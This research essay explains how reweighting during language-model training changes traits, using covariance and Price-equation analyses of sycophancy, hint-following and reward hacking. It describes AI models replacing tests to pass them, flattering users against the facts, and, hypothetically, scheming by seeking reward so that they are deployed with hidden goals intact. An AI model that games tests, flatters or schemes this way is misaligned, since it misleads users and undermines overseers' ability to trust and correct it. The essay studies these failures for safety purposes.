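When researchers dropped every known reward hack from training, attempts to replace the tests still became more common, because they also occurred in correct, rewarded solutions. If weights largely determine what training does, we should be able to predict such side effects from the weights and the answers they apply to.

### Reward as selection

In the common update, the reward affects an answer's weight but is not part of the policy's input. (Conditional training, which puts a "good" marker in the text, is an exception.)

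Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action, and that those computations need not involve any thought of reward. On this account, an agent that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin mostly becomes better at recognising rubbish and picking it up. Turner therefore considers the word "reward" misleading and suggests "cognition-updater" instead.

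Some alignment researchers make the same point by comparing training to breeding. A breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds from those that do. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though none was ever rewarded with a biscuit. Selection therefore acts on everything that goes along with success. Turner points out that if the goal is the only red object in a maze, selecting agents that reach the goal also selects agents that reach red objects. In one case, an agent learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right.

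The breeding analogy is limited because breeders wait for useful variation to turn up, while gradient descent computes which small change to a single network will help. Selection favours high-scoring policies, but training may never reach one if every path to it passes through worse policies.

A trained model may still come to pursue reward. A language model can contain information about what reward is and produce reasoning about how a grader will mark its answer, and researchers have seen such reasoning emerge during training. If an answer containing it earns a high reward, the update reinforces the reasoning too. Turner accepts that reward can become an agent's goal, but argues that this isn't the default and limits the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. In a comment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that trained policies probably aren't purely optimising anything,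 but doubted that they would depart from reward-seeking in the particular ways Turner described.

The behavioural selection model, which alignment researchers proposed in 2025, applies this reasoning to motives. It describes how training selects among cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence what the AI does. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to reinforce it. At least three kinds of motive could then get the highest reward. An AI might want reward itself. It might want something in the distant future and seek reward so that developers deploy it with that goal intact. Researchers call this scheming. Or it might have several narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, that together produce the best-scoring answers.

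If all three kinds of model write the same answers in training, those answers get the same weights, even though the models might behave very differently once deployed. Choosing between them requires adding assumptions to the selection model about which patterns networks form most easily, based on pretraining, simplicity or speed. The selection model also leaves out much that could matter. A model may change its goals by reflecting on them, and developers test models and retrain those that misbehave. Early events can also have lasting effects, because a policy that was penalised for a clumsy hack may never try a subtler one that would have earned a high reward.

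These arguments are qualitative. For traits that we can measure in the answers, we can calculate how much selection should change them.

### The covariance formula

Let T be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a policy's answers get non-negative weights w, and training makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times its weight. The trait's new rate is then E[wT]/E[w], where E is the average over the old policy's answers. Subtracting the old rate, E[T], gives

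change in the trait's rate = (E[wT] − E[w]E[T]) / E[w] = Cov(w, T) / E[w]

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait have above-average weights. The reward affects the covariance only through w, so it doesn't matter whether the trait caused the high reward or merely accompanied it.

The table below uses the four equally likely answers from the earlier example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.0 in every row. Here, answers A and C flatter the user, so half the answers are flattering before training.

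| Weights | Flattery after training |
|---|---|
| Equal for all four | 50% |
| Keep the top three | 67% |
| Keep the top two | 50% |
| Keep the top one | 100% |
| exp(r/β), β = 5 | 51% |
| exp(r/β), β = 0.5 | 60% |
| exp(r/β), β = 0.1 | 88% |

The flattering answers have an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.4, but this gap doesn't determine whether flattery becomes more common. Keeping the top two answers leaves the rate of flattery at half, because one of the two flatters. A developer who switches to keeping only the top answer might expect slightly better answers and get a model that always flatters.

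A trait can change even when it is uncorrelated with reward. If B and C are the flattering answers, the flattering and non-flattering answers both have an average reward of 0.5. Exponential weights with β = 0.5 still lower flattery to 43%, because the single best answer gets the most weight and is not flattering.

For a yes-or-no trait with rate p, the formula becomes

p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / E[w]

where w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of answers with and without the trait. The factor p(1 − p) means that a very rare trait grows slowly at first, however useful it is, and a trait that never occurs can't grow at all. This matters for reward-seeking thoughts, which presumably start out rare. In one toy model, they can still win if they help across many training tasks while ordinary skills help only in their own task, because every task then adds to the same trait. That model has no language-model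 data behind it yet.

The baseline also affects which traits grow. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves the covariance formula for weighted records of an AI agent's runs, and shows that a trait can be associated with low scores overall but with high weights. Suppose checking one's work raises the score from 0.9 to 1.0 on an easy task and from 0.1 to 0.2 on a hard one. If easy and hard runs are equally common, and agents check in 10% of easy runs and 90% of hard ones, runs with a check average 0.28 and runs without one average 0.82. Weights based on raw scores would therefore discourage checking, while subtracting each task's average score first, much as GRPO does for each prompt, would encourage it.

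Yi and Song kept the language model frozen and used such weights to train a controller that chooses an agent's next step, such as retrieving information, checking a result or submitting. Across six kinds of task, the number of runs with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080. On research questions, the share of runs that submitted too early also rose, by 25 percentage points.

This is weak evidence for the formula. The training data included runs from an exploratory controller as well as the original one, so some of the increase in checking may come from imitating the explorer. On coding tasks, where checking increased most, the scoring also gave credit for checks. Yi and Song also state that their theorem describes ideal reweighting, not the controller they deployed.

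### Why real updates can go the other way

The formula holds if training fits the reweighted answers completely. According to *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), this happens when the model can represent the selected distribution and minimises its average cross-entropy loss, the usual loss in SFT, on the selected text. If the model cannot represent that distribution, it ends up with the closest one it can represent, as measured by KL divergence.

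Reinforcement learning instead takes small steps, and even the direction can differ. Suppose a model can give three answers, each with its own adjustable score.

| | Probability | Flattering? | Reward | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | yes | 0 | −0.070 |
| Q | 0.1 | yes | 1 | +0.086 |
| R | 0.4 | no | 0.1 | −0.016 |

Flattering answers have an average reward of 0.17, against 0.10 for the others. If training fitted the reward-weighted answers completely, flattery would rise from 60% to 71%. But one gradient step of size 1 lowers it to 59.4%. The policy writes the flattering answer P far more often than the flattering answer Q, so the update pushes P down almost as hard as it pushes Q up, and P loses more probability than Q gains because it starts with more. As Q becomes more common, further steps will eventually raise flattery.

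GRPO's weights average zero within each group, so we can't divide by their mean, and there is no reweighted distribution for the policy to fit. At best, we can use the covariance of the weights with a trait to predict the direction in which a step changes the trait, and this example shows that this prediction can also be wrong.

### Flattery in RLHF

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the covariance formula to the ideal outcome of RLHF. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user's prompt expresses. The best policy under the KL penalty is the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β), so for any prompt

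change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and Z is the average weight. (Shapira and colleagues use β for what is 1/β here.) When β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the change is approximately Cov(A, r)/β. Agreement then grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

When β is small, the highest rewards largely determine which behaviour grows. In a case like their counterexample, every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 5. The average reward is therefore higher for agreeing answers (1) than for corrections (0.5). If half the answers agree at first, training with β = 5 raises agreement to 51%, but training with β = 1 lowers it to 15%, because the few corrections with a reward of 5 receive most of the weight. The same reward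 model can therefore make a policy more or less sycophantic, depending on the size of the penalty.

Another of their theorems covers best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and the software returns the one with the highest reward. An answer's effective weight is N·Uᴺ⁻¹, where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than it does. Agreement increases if it is positively correlated with this weight. If the model draws answers independently from A to D in the first example, flattery rises from 50% to 62.5% at N = 2 and 74% at N = 4. It doesn't reach 100% because the draws often miss A.

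#### Where the reward's bias comes from

Selection can amplify agreement only if the reward model favours it, which depends on how people compared agreeing answers with corrections in the training data. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices exactly, the difference in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer over the correction.

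Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with a correction and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which are absurd, beat it only 1% of the time. People then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of agreement winning are −0.09, so the reward gap is negative. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake.

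#### Testing the direction of change

They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they used system prompts to generate 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the figure was similar for all three reward models.

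They then ran best-of-N on ordinary answers to the same prompts. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward, and decreased on the others. This supports using the reward gap to forecast the direction of change. The test was fairly easy, though, because a reward model had already scored agreement higher before selection began. The main new finding is that the gap carried over from answers written on instruction to ordinary ones. The instructions may also have affected style, so part of the gap could reflect higher reward for encouraging language.

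The model was also more sycophantic after PPO than before it. That result pools all the prompts, so it doesn't show whether sycophancy moved in the predicted direction on each group of them. The paper also doesn't compare the size of any change with the theorem's prediction.

#### A penalty that cancels the amplification

Their proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt that expresses a false belief. The smallest amount that prevents an increase is

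λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) for agreeing answers and corrections. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest one to ordinary RLHF, in KL divergence, that is no more sycophantic than the starting model.

For A to D with β = 0.5, λ is 0.2. Subtracting it from A and C makes A tie with B at 0.8 and C tie with D at 0, so flattery stays at exactly 50%. The correction doesn't reduce any sycophancy the model already had.

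Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. Doing so would require a detector that recognises agreement even when the user only implies a belief and the answer only partly endorses it. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### The Price equation and trait hitchhiking

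The biologist George Price published a more general formula in 1970 to describe how a population's average trait changes between generations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models. Let s be an answer's trait score and Δs the change in that score after a training step. Instead of the training weight w, they use ω = π_new/π_old, the factor by which the step actually changed the answer's probability. Then

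change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term, selection, is a shift of probability towards answers with higher or lower scores. The second, transmission, is a change in the score of the same answer. If we judge a trait from the prompt and answer alone, transmission is zero, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission can matter for traits inside the network, since a new version of the model may process the same text differently.

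Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if selection changes it even though the reward doesn't target it. They compare this to a Soviet experiment in which Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, but the foxes also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

Their toy model had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Higher-quality answers were more likely to earn reward, and a second trait was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The Price equation reproduced these changes exactly because, for a trait with fixed scores, E[ωs] is the new average, which makes the equation true by definition. Estimates from samples were also accurate, with a final error of at most 0.0052 when each update used at least 64 samples.

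#### Following the user's hints

They then trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they checked how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong option. A score of 1 means the model always copies the hint.

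When hints were right at most a quarter of the time, the score was still near zero after 100 updates. When 50% of hints were right, one of three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint. At 75% and 90%, two of three runs did.

A simple calculation explains the threshold. For a model that can't do the arithmetic and guesses among four options, copying a hint and choosing another option pay as follows:

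| Hint is right | Reward for copying it | Reward for another option |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Copying hints earns more reward only when they are right more than 25% of the time. The covariance at the start of training therefore correctly distinguishes the conditions where some runs became sycophantic from those where none did. But it doesn't predict which runs within a condition will become sycophantic. Those runs used the same weighting rule and differed only in their random seeds. Some probably avoided sycophancy because they learned arithmetic early, and a model that can solve the problem earns more reward by solving it than by copying the hint.

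Averaged over the three runs in each condition, the Price estimate ended within 0.016 of the measured change. This is impressive as measurement, but it isn't a forecast, because calculating ω requires the model that the update produced, and by then one could measure its sycophancy directly. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the equation as a form of accounting. It is useful for attributing a change in behaviour to particular training steps, but forecasting a whole run would require a further model of how the policy and the trait evolve together.

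#### Features inside the network

The second test came closer to forecasting. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths for 20 updates and tracked 15 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Before training, five were more active in correct answers, five were less active, and five had almost no correlation with correctness. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the features' response to a given text couldn't change and transmission was zero.

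Features that went with correct answers generally became more active, those that went with incorrect answers became less active, and the rest stayed close to their starting levels. The correlation with reward before training therefore indicated the direction of change but not its size. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The Price estimates again closely matched the measured changes, with a correlation of 0.98.

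When every layer was trained instead, transmission appeared. Its average size was 55.2% of the average observed change for the five features associated with correct answers, and 2.1% for the five associated with wrong answers. Feature 27505, one of the first five, became less active over the first three updates in all three runs, even though its correlation with reward implied an increase. Selection alone would have raised its activity by about 0.10, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15.

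The estimates were least reliable for these first three updates because the policy moved so far that 512 sampled answers had an effective sample size of only 6 to 12. A follow-up with fresh samples, which needed no importance ratios, confirmed the opposite signs for feature 27505 but showed that some of the original estimates were wrong. In one run, the estimated selection on a control feature was +0.009, while the direct measurement was −0.042. The overall correlation for this experiment, 0.999, depends heavily on the large early changes and falls to 0.90 without them.

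### Where generalisation enters

The transmission term is zero for behaviour that we can see in the answers, so it can't account for what the weights fail to predict about that behaviour. When training on honest code made a model hack more, the Price equation still held exactly. Hacks had weight zero in training, but the update made them more likely on new problems, so ω was higher for hacks on average, and the selection term already included this generalisation.

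This is easier to see if we split the selection term in two. For a trait judged from the text, and weights with a positive mean,

change in the trait = Cov(w, s)/E[w] + Cov(ω − w/E[w], s)

The first part is the change predicted from the weights alone. The second is the difference between that prediction and what the network did. This difference includes the effects of generalisation through shared parameters, small step sizes, sampling noise and the optimiser's rescaling of gradients. In the three-answer example, it was large enough to reverse the direction of the change, even though the answers shared no parameters.

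The division between selection and transmission also depends on what we count as a member of the population. Soubki and colleagues count pairs of prompts and answers. If we instead count prompts, and score each one by how often the model flatters in response to it, then training doesn't change how common each prompt is, so selection is zero and the whole change is transmission. Both descriptions are correct, but neither lets us predict what the next update will do.

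The experiment on all layers measured transmission only in the narrower sense of how a fixed text activates a network's features. This could matter for motives. If developers had an internal measure of deceptive intent, it could change because the model writes different answers or because it produces the same answers with different internal activity. Reading the answers would reveal only the first kind of change. Soubki and colleagues suggest monitoring such measures during training, but warn that the network may come to represent the concept differently, so developers would have to keep checking that the measure still works.

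None of these studies measures the second part of the split, the gap between what the training weights predict and how behaviour changes on new prompts. The hint experiment would be a good place to start, because the researchers saved the model after each of its 100 updates. GRPO's weights have a mean of zero, so the researchers would have to replace the first part with a forecast of the direction and size of the change in hint-following at each step, based on the covariance between those weights and hint-following in the training answers. Comparing these forecasts with the measured changes on the 512 test questions would show how large the error is at each step, and whether the errors cancel or accumulate. Repeating this for traits with no obvious link to the task would test whether developers could use the method to predict side effects they aren't already looking for.
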